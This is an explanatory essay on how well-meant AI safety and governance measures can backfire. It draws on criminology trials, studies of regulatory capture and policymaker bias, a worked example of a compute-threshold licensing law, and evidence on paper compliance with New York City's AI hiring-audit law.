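# How well-intentioned AI governance and safety research can cause harm, and how to check a proposal for it

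## What it means for well-meant safety work to do harm, and how often it happens

AI safety work is technical research, testing, policy design and advocacy meant to reduce harm from AI. Most people who do it mean well, but they can still make matters worse. The best-measured examples come from other fields. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme called Scared Straight, which brought young people into the prison to frighten them away from crime. In a randomised trial, 41% of those who attended committed new offences within six months, compared with 11% of those who did not (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*).

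### Backfire, side harm and failure

A measure backfires when it worsens the harm it was meant to reduce. It does side harm when it damages something else, which can happen even if it achieves its aim. Suppose a legislature requires every developer (a company or state body that builds advanced AI models) to test new models for dangerous abilities and report the results. If developers respond by looking less hard for those abilities, and more dangerous models reach the public, the law has backfired. If the tests work but cost so much that small university groups leave the field, the law has done side harm.

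Alternatively, developers might run the tests, file the reports and release exactly the models they would have released anyway. The law would then have failed, wasting money and perhaps the chance of passing a better law, but it would not have put anyone in more danger from AI.

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. One event can be both a backfire and an externality, because "externality" refers to who is affected, while "backfire" and "side harm" refer to what is damaged. The legislators in the example would suffer almost none of the harm if badly tested models hurt the public.

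All of these judgements depend on what would have happened without the measure (the counterfactual). If AI-assisted fraud rises by 10% in the year after a new rule but would have risen by 30% without it, the rule helped, even though a critic may call it a backfire. Officials can just as easily make the opposite mistake, claiming success when fraud falls by 5% although it would have fallen by 15% without the rule.

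### Why good intentions miscarry

The sociologist Robert Merton (1936), in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, named five causes of such consequences. The simplest is ignorance, because people have to act before they know enough and may not have time to learn more. For example, a legislature that sets a licensing threshold by the computing power used in training cannot know how much ability developers will later get out of smaller models.

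Error is a mistake in reasoning or execution. Merton thought it often came from habit, when people assume that what worked before will work again. For example, a regulator might copy the certification process for aircraft, whose designs last for decades, and find that the developer has replaced the AI model before its certification is finished.

Merton called the next cause the "imperious immediacy of interest", meaning that people want the intended result so badly that they ignore other consequences. After a scandal over a chatbot, for example, a minister may rush to shut it down without considering that its users will move to a less supervised service. Basic values can have a similar effect when people act from duty and so don't weigh the results. A researcher who believes that all science must be open may publish a method for removing a model's safeguards and consider it irrelevant who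 will use it.

The last case is the self-defeating prediction, which fails because people heard it. For example, an analyst predicts that developers will keep their voluntary safety promises, so officials drop a planned law. The developers then stop keeping the promises, because they had kept them only to avoid that law.

Merton also pointed out that unanticipated consequences need not be bad. More study helps with ignorance and some kinds of error, but it helps much less when a minister or researcher does not want to look at the consequences, which is a reason to have someone else do it.

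In *Intellectuals and Society* (2010), the economist Thomas Sowell, a long-standing critic of government intervention, contrasts engineers with people whose work begins and ends with ideas. An engineer whose bridge falls down cannot explain away the failure. A writer on social policy answers mainly to peers, who may admire an idea for being clever or congenial, and if the policy goes wrong, strangers bear the harm while the writer's career continues. This is an argument about incentives, and it does not show that any particular idea is mistaken. It also applies to more people than Sowell's usual targets, since someone who wrongly argues against an AI rule suffers no more for the mistake than someone who wrongly argues for one. How far AI policy researchers fit this description is a question for the check on incentives.

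### How often measured programmes backfire

Some fields have the external test that Sowell finds missing. Criminologists, for example, have compared treated and untreated groups since the 1930s, and a few have looked specifically for harm.

Their oldest case is the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts, which the Harvard physician Richard Clarke Cabot founded in 1935. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. Staff sorted 650 boys from working-class districts into 325 matched pairs and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. From 1939 to 1945, counsellors visited the chosen boys about twice a month, tutored them, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys got no special services. Staff had to cut the study to 253 pairs in 1942 because of wartime shortages.

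Researchers who checked court records in 1948 and 1956 found no difference in crime between the two groups. The criminologist Joan McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, then traced the men into middle age. The treated men had fared worse than the untreated men in criminal behaviour, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction. In the terms above, the extra crime was a backfire and the other outcomes were side harms. Yet the treated men's answers to McCord's questions about the programme suggested that it had helped them.

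The finding is open to some doubt. McCord could not locate 26 of the men at first, and as Welsh and colleagues point out, the 1978 analysis did not keep the matched pairs together. If one man in a pair is missing, an analyst should drop his partner too, or the two groups may no longer be comparable. Zimmerman, Welsh and Zane set out to reanalyse the crime results for this reason. Staff also made exceptions to the coin toss. They put 40 boys in the same group as their brothers, and matched eight boys only after the programme had begun.

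The earlier finding on early deaths has since become doubtful. By 2018 Welsh's team had confirmed that 446 of the 506 men were dead and, according to Northeastern University, found no significant difference between the groups in age at death or cause of death. Welsh suggested that the earlier finding "might have been a singular event". His team had not yet examined crime over the men's whole lives. Of the three follow-ups that looked at crime, one found harm, and its method had a weakness.

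Scared Straight gives stronger evidence, because several teams tested the idea independently. A television documentary made the New Jersey programme famous in 1979 by showing that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months. Although the film had no comparison group, more than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme. Petrosino and colleagues found nine trials of prison visits in eight American states between 1967 and 1992, with 946 participants. In a Michigan trial, 43% of the participants reoffended, compared with 17% of the controls. In California, police arrested 81% of the participants and 67% of the controls. The gap in Illinois was small, 17% against 12%, and participants, parents and teachers there unanimously supported the programme.

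Across the seven trials whose figures the reviewers could pool, the odds ratio was 1.72, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 2.62. An odds ratio compares the odds of reoffending in the two groups, and 1 would mean no effect. If 20 in 100 young people would have reoffended anyway, a ratio of 1.72 implies that about 30 in 100 would after a prison visit. The New Jersey trial had the most dramatic result but also the worst flaw, because three of the eleven agencies that referred young people did not assign them properly. The reviewers therefore recalculated without it, and the ratio fell to 1.47, with an interval from 1.03 to 2.11, according to the Cochrane Library version of the review, *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (2013). The recalculated ratio still indicates harm, but the harm is smaller and only just distinguishable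 from no effect.

People remember these cases because they went wrong, so estimating how often programmes do harm requires including the ones that nobody remembers. In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) examined 15 systematic reviews covering 574 studies of crime prevention programmes aimed at individuals. In 22 of the studies (3.8%), treated people offended significantly more than the comparison group. Many of the studies reported more than one result. Of the 645 results, 36% were beneficial and 60.6% showed no significant effect.

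| Type of programme | Studies | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | 7 | 2 | 28.6% |
| Follow-up visits after domestic violence calls | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Boot camps | 32 | 5 | 15.6% |
| Court-ordered treatment for domestic violence | 10 | 1 | 10.0% |
| Non-custodial sentences compared with custody | 23 | 2 | 8.7% |
| Drug treatment in prison | 55 | 4 | 7.3% |
| Drug courts | 154 | 5 | 3.2% |
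| Anti-bullying programmes in schools | 53 | 1 | 1.9% |
| Seven other types, including mentoring and parent training | 230 | 0 | 0% |

The 3.8% could be too high. If none of the programmes had an effect, about 16 of 645 results would still appear harmful by chance at the usual 5% significance level, and Welsh and Rocque say they cannot rule out sampling error. Ten of the 22 studies that found harm also reported good or neutral results on other outcomes.

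The count could equally be too low. Small trials miss real harm. In the Scared Straight row, five of the seven trials count as "no significant effect", although all seven taken together point to a harmful programme. Evaluators may also leave bad results unpublished. Fifteen of the 22 harmful studies were dissertations or unpublished government reports, which an ordinary search of journals would have missed. The count also covers only offending, so it includes backfires but not side harms.

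### Why these rates do not carry over to AI

There is no good reason to believe that one AI safety measure in 26 backfires. The true rate might be much higher or lower.

The harm done by a national AI law is harder to measure than the harm done by counselling. Cabot's staff could toss a coin to decide which boys to counsel, but a national law applies to every developer in the country at once. That leaves no untreated group for comparison, and the technology changes so quickly that the previous year is a poor substitute. Welsh and Rocque also chose to count only programmes aimed at individuals, to stay consistent with an earlier review by McCord, and so left out ten reviews of measures aimed at places such as city centres. Their rate of harm therefore excludes such measures, and most AI rules are even less like counselling one boy than those measures are.

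The outcomes also differ in how easily they can be measured. Courts record new offences within months and in large enough numbers to count. Some of the harms that AI safety work aims to prevent are rare or have never happened, so a measure could double the risk of one without any effect showing up in the data for years. The rate of harmful measures also doesn't reflect how much good or harm each one does. If 25 measures each do a little good and one does enormous damage, it is misleading to summarise the result as "one in 26".

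Safety work can also do harm through the reactions it provokes. Unlike a teenager on a prison tour, developers can respond by hiring lawyers, moving abroad or racing a rival to market, and published research is available to people its author never had in mind. Trials like those criminologists run, which test a single programme in isolation, would miss most of these effects even if somebody could arrange them for AI.

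Some qualitative lessons carry over. Approval from the people involved is weak evidence that a programme helped, since both the Massachusetts men and the Illinois families spoke well of programmes that may have hurt them. Programmes more often have no detectable effect than cause harm. The rate of harm varies so much between types of programme, from zero to more than a quarter, that an average for "safety work" would be of little use even if one existed.

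### "This will backfire" as a stock argument

People who learn about Scared Straight are tempted to see backfire everywhere, and the temptation is old. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1991) studied two centuries of opposition to reform, from the French Revolution through the extension of the vote to the welfare state, and found opponents using the same three arguments each time. They argued that a reform would worsen the problem it addressed (perversity), change nothing (futility) or endanger an earlier achievement (jeopardy). These arguments correspond closely to backfire, mere failure and one kind of side harm.

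Hirschman accepted that reforms can have perverse effects, but he complained that people assert these effects far more often than they demonstrate them, partly because they enjoy making reformers look foolish. He found stock arguments among reformers too, such as the claim that disaster will follow unless everyone acts at once, which is also familiar in debates about AI.

Supporters of a rule may assume, without checking, that it does no harm. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky make this criticism of advocates of the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protective measures. In an Econlib article on risk that is openly hostile to much safety regulation, they write that these advocates take for granted "that there are no health detriments from the proposed regulation". Whether or not that is fair to every advocate, anyone who claims that an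 AI rule will or won't cause harm needs evidence.

A claim that a measure will backfire needs a mechanism and evidence, just as a claim of benefit does. Anyone making the claim has to explain who will act differently because of the measure, and how that leads to more of the harm in question. Criminologists can sometimes show through trials that a programme does harm while still disputing why. One popular explanation is that delinquents brought together in groups encourage each other, but Welsh and Rocque found harm in some programmes that treated adults one at a time. AI policy seldom has such trials, so a claim of harm depends more on the mechanism and on whatever evidence exists for each step in it.

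To check a proposal, a reviewer first examines the incentives of the people behind it and who would bear the consequences if they are wrong. The reviewer then traces how the rule or research project could do harm and works out how competing developers would respond. Only after these steps can the reviewer estimate whether the proposal does more good than harm, and ask outside critics to challenge that estimate. The next steps are to decide what to publish and whether to act alone, and then to plan precautions for any hazardous tests. The final step is a pilot, with measurements that could reveal harm and a way to withdraw the rule or project if they do.

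## Examining incentives and who pays for mistakes

A reviewer can start by listing in a table, for each person or organisation behind a proposal, who gains if it goes ahead, who loses if it fails, when the failure would become apparent, and whether the proposer would hear about it. The table below covers four kinds of proposer, each with an invented but typical project. A licence here means official permission to train or sell a large AI model. A policy fellow is a specialist who works in a government office while an outside body pays their salary.

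| Proposer and project | Who gains if it goes ahead | Who pays if it fails | When failure would show | Would the proposer hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-tank author: a licence for large models | The author (citations, interviews, the next grant); perhaps large developers, if small rivals cannot afford the licence | Small developers and their customers; the public, if licensed models are still dangerous | Years after the law takes effect | Perhaps not, since nobody has to report back and the author may have moved to another subject |
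| Safety researcher at a developer: a new safety training method | The researcher (publication, promotion); the employer, which gets a model that is easier to sell | Users and outsiders, if the method hides dangerous behaviour instead of removing it | Within weeks for common faults, perhaps years for rare ones | Usually, if colleagues or customers find the fault; less often if another company copies the method |
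| Grant-maker: salaries for policy fellows | The foundation (influence, contacts); the fellows (careers); the offices (free staff) | The public, if the advice is one-sided | Rarely at any clear moment, because many people shape each law | Seldom, because grantees who want more money prefer to report good news |
| Legislator: a law that makes developers report test results | The legislator (credit with voters and some donors) | Developers, through the cost of compliance; the public, if the reports miss dangers | Often after the next election | Quickly from companies, slowly or never from people who were harmed |

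The warning sign is that the proposer is rewarded early while other people bear the harm later. All four rows of the table show this pattern to some degree. The safety researcher has the best chance of learning from a mistake. The legislator gets plenty of feedback, but mostly from one side. A company that has to hire compliance staff will complain at once, while someone who loses money to an AI-assisted fraud may never learn that better testing would have prevented it.

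A bad incentive is a reason to examine an argument more closely, not to reject it. The reviewer should also fill in the table for the proposal's opponents. For example, a trade association that opposes the licence saves its members money as soon as the bill fails, and it loses nothing if an unlicensed model later hurts people.

### Credit for adoption and slow feedback

Adoption is much easier to measure than results. A think tank can tell its funders within a year that a legislature took up three of its recommendations. To show that those recommendations made anyone safer, it would need several years of data and a good estimate of what would have happened without them. An author who depends on the next grant therefore has a reason to recommend a rule that will pass instead of one that will work, and to leave out doubts that might discourage a minister from adopting it.

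Slow feedback makes this worse. McCord's follow-up of the Massachusetts boys appeared more than thirty years after the counselling ended. Someone who drafts an AI law may change jobs several times before its effects are clear. The only quick responses come from editors, colleagues and funders, who judge the idea rather than its results, much as Sowell complained.

### Funders, careers and the AI industry

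In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied how companies influence American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, grant-makers and think-tank experts, including a few from Europe. They did not approach anyone who was working for a company developing general-purpose AI models at the time. They defined regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. Under this definition, lobbying that fails or that improves a law is not capture.

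In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important channel of influence. Experts also mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in 10, and companies' control of information about their own systems in 9. Officials' deference to the status of industry figures and influence over the media each came up in 7.

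Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed worried more that companies would secure weak rules or none than that they would seek strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviews discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, though people often suspect large developers of it. Most interviewees also did not think that regulatory capture had already happened in the United States. Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more severe in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, where they write of "government complicity". Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and the interviews record what well-placed people believed in early 2024, so they cannot establish how often industry pressure changed a law.

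Funders can shape a field without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". An author supported this way can truthfully say that no funder altered a word, even though funders helped decide who could write for a living. Foundations can select people in the same way. If two or three foundations pay for most of the work on a subject, an author who offends one of them has few others to approach.

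Researchers who study influence face the same problem. The lead author of the interview study was a policy fellow at RAND, an American research institute, and gifts from RAND's supporters paid for the work. The paper discloses both facts. It covers only corporate influence, though it acknowledges that other interest groups affect policy in different ways. A reviewer filling in the table would want to know who the donors were and what they hoped the research would achieve.

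Outside money also reaches government offices directly. One interviewee said that some government posts have no public funding or need a third party to pay for them, and companies can fill that gap. The argument for this is that officials get expertise they would otherwise lack, and that companies also suffer from badly designed rules. The former staffer thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made congressional offices less likely to choose "the most extreme" forms of regulation. That could prevent a bad law or a necessary one. The same doubt would apply if a foundation that fears an AI catastrophe paid for fellows who favour stricter regulation. For any fellow, a reviewer can ask who pays the salary, who chose the person, and where earlier fellows work now.

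Lawmakers in a hurry are especially exposed to self-interested advice. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 paper on technology regulation, argues that policymakers who know little about a technology turn to the dominant companies for advice, and that those companies have a stake in the outcome.

Undisclosed industry ties are a related problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and colleagues, did not disclose the for-profit industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors. The five included Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. A lawmaker who knew of these ties might have weighed the article's argument differently, though the omission does not make the argument wrong.

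Career prospects can create a similar incentive. An official who hopes to work for a developer has a reason not to offend one, even before any company makes an offer. One think-tank expert told Wei and colleagues that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first AI rules. Two interviewees independently cited Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the French developer Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Other interviewees did not consider moves from government to industry a major issue yet. Banning such moves would also make it harder for governments to recruit the people they need who understand the technology. In a policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, von Knebel notes that temporary staff exchanges build expertise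 but raise the same concern about incentives.

Loyalty to a community can have the same effect even without the offer of money or a job. One AI ethics researcher described standing among outspoken critics of corporate influence at a conference, asking how many had ever had ties to the developer DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. People who work on AI safety can face similar pressure. If a researcher's friends, colleagues and future referees all favour a licensing law, the researcher risks more by doubting it in public than by supporting it.

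### Political spending on both sides

Two networks of political groups spent heavily to influence AI policy in the November 2026 US midterms. Public First, which Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped fund, supports stricter regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, favors light federal rules. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million.

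Their results show why counting wins is a poor measure. Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of its races still undecided. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would probably have won without its help. Neither count measures whether the winners will pass laws that reduce harm.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him, and he lost. None of this spending depended on how well his law worked, so all other legislators could learn from the race was that writing an AI law attracts powerful supporters and opponents.

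Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project accused the Leading the Future network of trying to intimidate lawmakers out of regulating AI, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Zac Moffatt, one of the network's strategists, had described its aim in September as "advancing responsible policies that protect workers, families, and communities". *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network's non-profit arm can run advertisements without naming its donors, and that the pro-regulation side also has a transparency problem.

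A developer that funds a campaign for regulation may sincerely believe the rules are necessary. It may also gain if the rules match what it already does and force competitors to catch up. The former staffer attributed this motive to some large companies. A reviewer should enter both the belief and the possible gain in the table.

### How policy professionals read evidence

People with no money at stake can still misread evidence. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019), in *Biased Policy Professionals*, tested 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DfID), then the British aid ministry. About a fifth of them saw a table of results and had to say whether a skin cream made rashes better or worse.

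| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The largest number, 223, makes the cream look effective. But 75% of those who used the cream got better (223 of 298), compared with 84% of those who did not (107 of 128), so the data are evidence against the cream. The other participants saw the same four numbers labeled as results from a study of whether raising the minimum wage increased the incomes of the poorest 40%. The researchers assigned people to a version at random and randomly swapped the column headings so that the correct answer varied.

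On the skin cream question, 65% of staff answered correctly, but only 45% did on the minimum wage question, which is worse than guessing. Mistakes about the minimum wage also varied with people's opinions about inequality. Staff who most strongly favoured equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the data correctly when it showed that a higher minimum wage had reduced the incomes of the poor. Those who most strongly favoured income differences were 7.2 points less likely to do so when it showed that the incomes of the poor had risen. Opinions about inequality made no detectable difference to answers about skin cream.

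These effects of opinion are smaller than the 20-point gap between the two topics, so ideology may not explain all of it. The minimum-wage question was also about a more complicated study, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how highly people rated each study.

In another test, staff chose between two treatments for a disease expected to infect 12,000 people. One would certainly save 4,000, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. 22% chose the gamble. When the researchers described the same options by the number who would die, 65% chose the gamble. A reviewer of an AI proposal can guard against this effect of wording by stating the proposal's main claim both as a gain and as a loss.

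Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied what happens when new results arrive. Their 400 respondents were policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, most of whom they met at development workshops or at the headquarters of two development banks. Respondents first estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, by spreading probabilities over a range of possible effects. They then saw invented study results that were, at random, two percentage points better or worse than they had expected, and estimated again. The size of the change gives a weight, k:

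new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

The weight a person gives a study, k, is 0 if they ignore it and 1 if they adopt its result. An even-handed person should give good and bad news the same weight, but in the main comparison k was about 0.17 higher for good news. Suppose someone expects a gain of 3 points and gives good news a weight of 0.6 and bad news a weight of 0.43. A result of 5 would raise their estimate to 4.2, while a result of 1 would lower it only to about 2.1.

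Respondents also paid too little attention to how uncertain each result was. Together, the two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than their starting beliefs and the evidence justified, with a range of uncertainty 31% too narrow. Policymakers knew less about the programmes than researchers did, but began with higher and more confident expectations. Researchers were not significantly less biased in how they updated their beliefs.

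These estimates are less certain than the skin-cream result. Nearly half of the answers gave a k below 0 or above 1, which may mean that people misunderstood the task or used some other rule. When Vivalt and Coville kept only the answers between 0 and 1, the good-news effect was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that people neglect uncertainty was also mixed. Both experiments concern development aid, and neither tested AI policy staff. Still, they give a reviewer good reason not to accept expertise or public service as proof that someone has read the evidence fairly.

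### Whether proposers should have a personal stake

A popular remedy for bad incentives is to make people who propose a measure suffer if it goes wrong. This works well for engineers who have to drive over a bridge they designed, because their loss would resemble everyone else's and come soon enough to influence the design.

Developers have a large stake in AI rules, but it differs from the public's. For example, a company worth $10 billion might be able to earn $1 billion by releasing a model now, with a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $500 billion. The expected harm to others is $5 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and releasing the model looks worthwhile to the company. Giving its managers a bigger financial stake in the company would make them more eager to release the model, unless the law could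 make them pay for all the harm.

This is why courts expect judges to have no stake in their cases. A disinterested adviser can safely tell a minister that a favourite policy has failed, but also has nothing to lose by being careless. People with no financial interest can still be biased. World Bank and DfID staff had no stake in the minimum-wage data and still misread them.

Safety researchers have a reason to care about the outcome if, as they sometimes point out, an AI catastrophe would kill or impoverish them too, but this shared risk is a poor check on their judgement. Any one researcher's paper changes the chance of catastrophe very slightly, while it may change that researcher's career a great deal. A catastrophe would also come too late for anyone to learn which proposals had been mistaken. Researchers may not share the other harms their proposals cause. If a licensing law closes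 small university groups, the researcher who proposed it may lose nothing, and may give the closures little weight if they believe that everyone's life is in danger.

A stake in being right is more useful. An author who publishes a specific prediction about a proposal, with a date, risks some reputation if the prediction is wrong, regardless of whether a company's profits rise or the world ends.

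### Disclosure, retraction and conditions for withdrawal

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. A useful statement includes the work's funders, roughly what proportion of the author's income they provide, any shares the author holds in AI companies, recent employers, jobs under discussion, and the author's position on the question before starting the work. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence, though one thought American laws on lobbying and foreign agents worked because officials enforced them strictly.

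Publicity may work better when somebody measures the bias itself. Banuri and colleagues describe research which found that basketball referees' bias towards their own group disappeared after the press reported it. But referees make thousands of comparable decisions, while a policy author makes very few.

Disclosure is a formality if it never changes who does the work. An author may list twenty affiliations without saying which one matters, or a committee may record a member's conflict of interest and then let that member draft the rule. One of Wei's interviewees had attended dinners where people interpreted the limits on gifts as loosely as they could.

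Authors need a reward for retracting a claim because they are usually penalised for it. A grant-maker could pay for the time it takes to write up a failed project, and count an honest withdrawal in the author's favour when deciding on the next grant. An employer could count it towards promotion. The reward should go to people who give up a claim they were known for; otherwise, authors will collect credit for correcting trivial errors. If an organisation has published recommendations for ten years and withdrawn none, its retraction policy probably has no effect.

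Conditions for withdrawing a measure are most useful when the proposer writes them before it starts, because people who discount bad news will find reasons to do so later. For example, the sponsor of a reporting law might promise to seek repeal or amendment if, two years after the law takes effect, independent testers find that developers' reports missed dangerous abilities in more than a fifth of the models tested. That condition has a date, a threshold and a source of evidence outside the companies. It also needs a named person, preferably not the sponsor, to decide whether it has been met.

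Vague wording such as "if serious problems emerge" commits nobody to anything. Another bad sign is a threshold so extreme that no plausible result could reach it. The clearest sign is a sponsor proposing a new way to measure the results once they approach the threshold.

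## Tracing how a proposed AI rule could do harm

People who propose an AI rule normally explain how it will help. A dark logic model is a step-by-step account, written before the rule takes effect, of how it could do harm. Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) suggested the method for public health programmes in *'Dark logic'*, after Bonell had led the evaluation of a programme that appeared to backfire.

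The Young People's Development Programme offered extra lessons, sport, arts and mentoring to English 13- to 15-year-olds whom teachers and social workers considered at risk. It aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy, drug use and exclusion from school. The evaluators compared 27 places that ran the programme with 27 similar places without it. After adjusting for other differences, they found nearly four times as many pregnancies among girls in the programme. The study did not assign young people at random, and many of them dropped out of it, so the programme may not have caused the whole gap. But the gap stayed large in every analysis they ran.

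They had not written down beforehand how the programme might do harm, so they had not collected the data to test an explanation. Afterwards they pieced together a likely one. The government had set targets for recruiting and keeping young people, and paid less attention to whether local staff followed the programme's design. Some staff responded sensibly to these targets and met them by having schools send pupils during the school day. Those pupils missed ordinary lessons and may have decided that adults saw them as delinquents.

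Bonell and colleagues then checked 43 evaluation plans that a major British funder had supported since 2010. Fourteen did not mention harm, and only one included research into how harm might occur.

They recommend three ways to find possible harms in advance: thinking through how people's choices will interact with the targets, budgets and rules around them, comparing the measure with similar ones that worked or went wrong, and asking the people who will have to carry it out. Cook, Hargreaves and colleagues (2018), in *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)*, used all three before a trial in Greater Manchester, where local volunteers were to give advice about drinking and challenge alcohol licences. Their advisers worried that volunteers recovering from addiction might relapse, and that shopkeepers might turn on people who opposed their licences. The team also saw that a bar unable to open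 in one area might open just across the boundary, so they kept neighbouring areas out of the comparison group, because extra drinking there would have made the programme look better than it was.

Bonell and colleagues applied this method to the youth programme when they already knew the result, so we don't know whether a team using it beforehand would have predicted the harm. A dark logic model is also only a list of hypotheses. Each one, like the stock arguments that Hirschman described, needs evidence before it counts against a proposal.

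### A licence for large training runs

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that would require a licence from a national agency to train any AI model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (its training compute). The left-hand column below gives the chain of events the sponsor intends. For each link, a reviewer asks who would adapt, how, and who would be hurt.

| Intended step | Who might adapt, and how | Who could be hurt |
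|---|---|---|
| Developers report any planned training run above the threshold | A developer stops just below it and gains ability in other ways, or trains the model abroad | The public, who face an equally capable model that no official has examined |
| The developer submits a safety plan and test results | Its staff choose tests that they expect the model to pass | Users who trust the model because it has a licence |
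| Agency staff examine the application | Short of specialists, they approve whatever has the right paperwork; a minister leans on them to favour or punish a company | The public; companies out of favour with the government |
| The agency demands changes or refuses a licence | Large developers absorb the cost, while smaller ones give up or sell themselves to a larger one | Small developers and their customers |
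| Fewer dangerous models reach the public, year after year | Opponents campaign to repeal the law and to block similar ones | People whom other AI rules would have protected |

In the first row, a developer that planned a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could cut it to 9 × 10^25 and need no licence. It could then recover much of the lost ability by letting the finished model work longer on each answer, which uses computing power after training. The agency could lower the threshold to 10^25, but then it would have to examine many more developers, including some whose models pose little danger. A sponsor who has thought about this will have a rule for counting computing power used after training, or a second test based on what the model can do.

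*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article by Guha and colleagues, addresses the third row's problem by examining whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. A licensing proposal that assumes an expert agency exists differs from one that includes the money and salaries to create it. The reviewer should trace the effects of the version that officials could actually run.

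### Paper compliance

Paper compliance means meeting a rule's formal demands without reducing the danger. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that this is a normal result of rules that sort AI systems into risk categories, because companies learn to design for the category. Paz offers no data, but there is some from New York City.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent audit each year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool is in use. The audit compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and ethnic group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum.

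For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

An employer that has published no audit may still be following the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview 35% is covered, but one that buys the same software and reverses those weights is not, and outsiders cannot see the difference. An employer without a published audit might also use no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have hidden the report on an obscure page of its website.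 Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." For this reason, they refused to conclude that nearly every employer was breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, score below that. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. An employer may save money by withholding a poor result, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs much more. The law may therefore have rewarded employers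 for hiding the results it was meant to reveal. Most employers in the sample recruit Cornell University graduates, so these rates may not hold for employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger collection, all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, but many were missing enough data on applicants' sex or ethnicity to affect the results. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, a ratio of 0.84. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and 15 of them advance. If all 50 are women, the rate for women is 57 out of 150, or 38%, and the ratio falls to 0.76, which is below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could fail the 0.8 test once they allowed for missing data in this way.

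In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published an audit of how the responsible city agency had enforced the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents. The agency mostly waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached it. It also had not consulted the city's technology office. The agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. DLA Piper is a law firm that sells compliance advice and so benefits if employers fear stricter enforcement, but the counts come from the Comptroller's audit.

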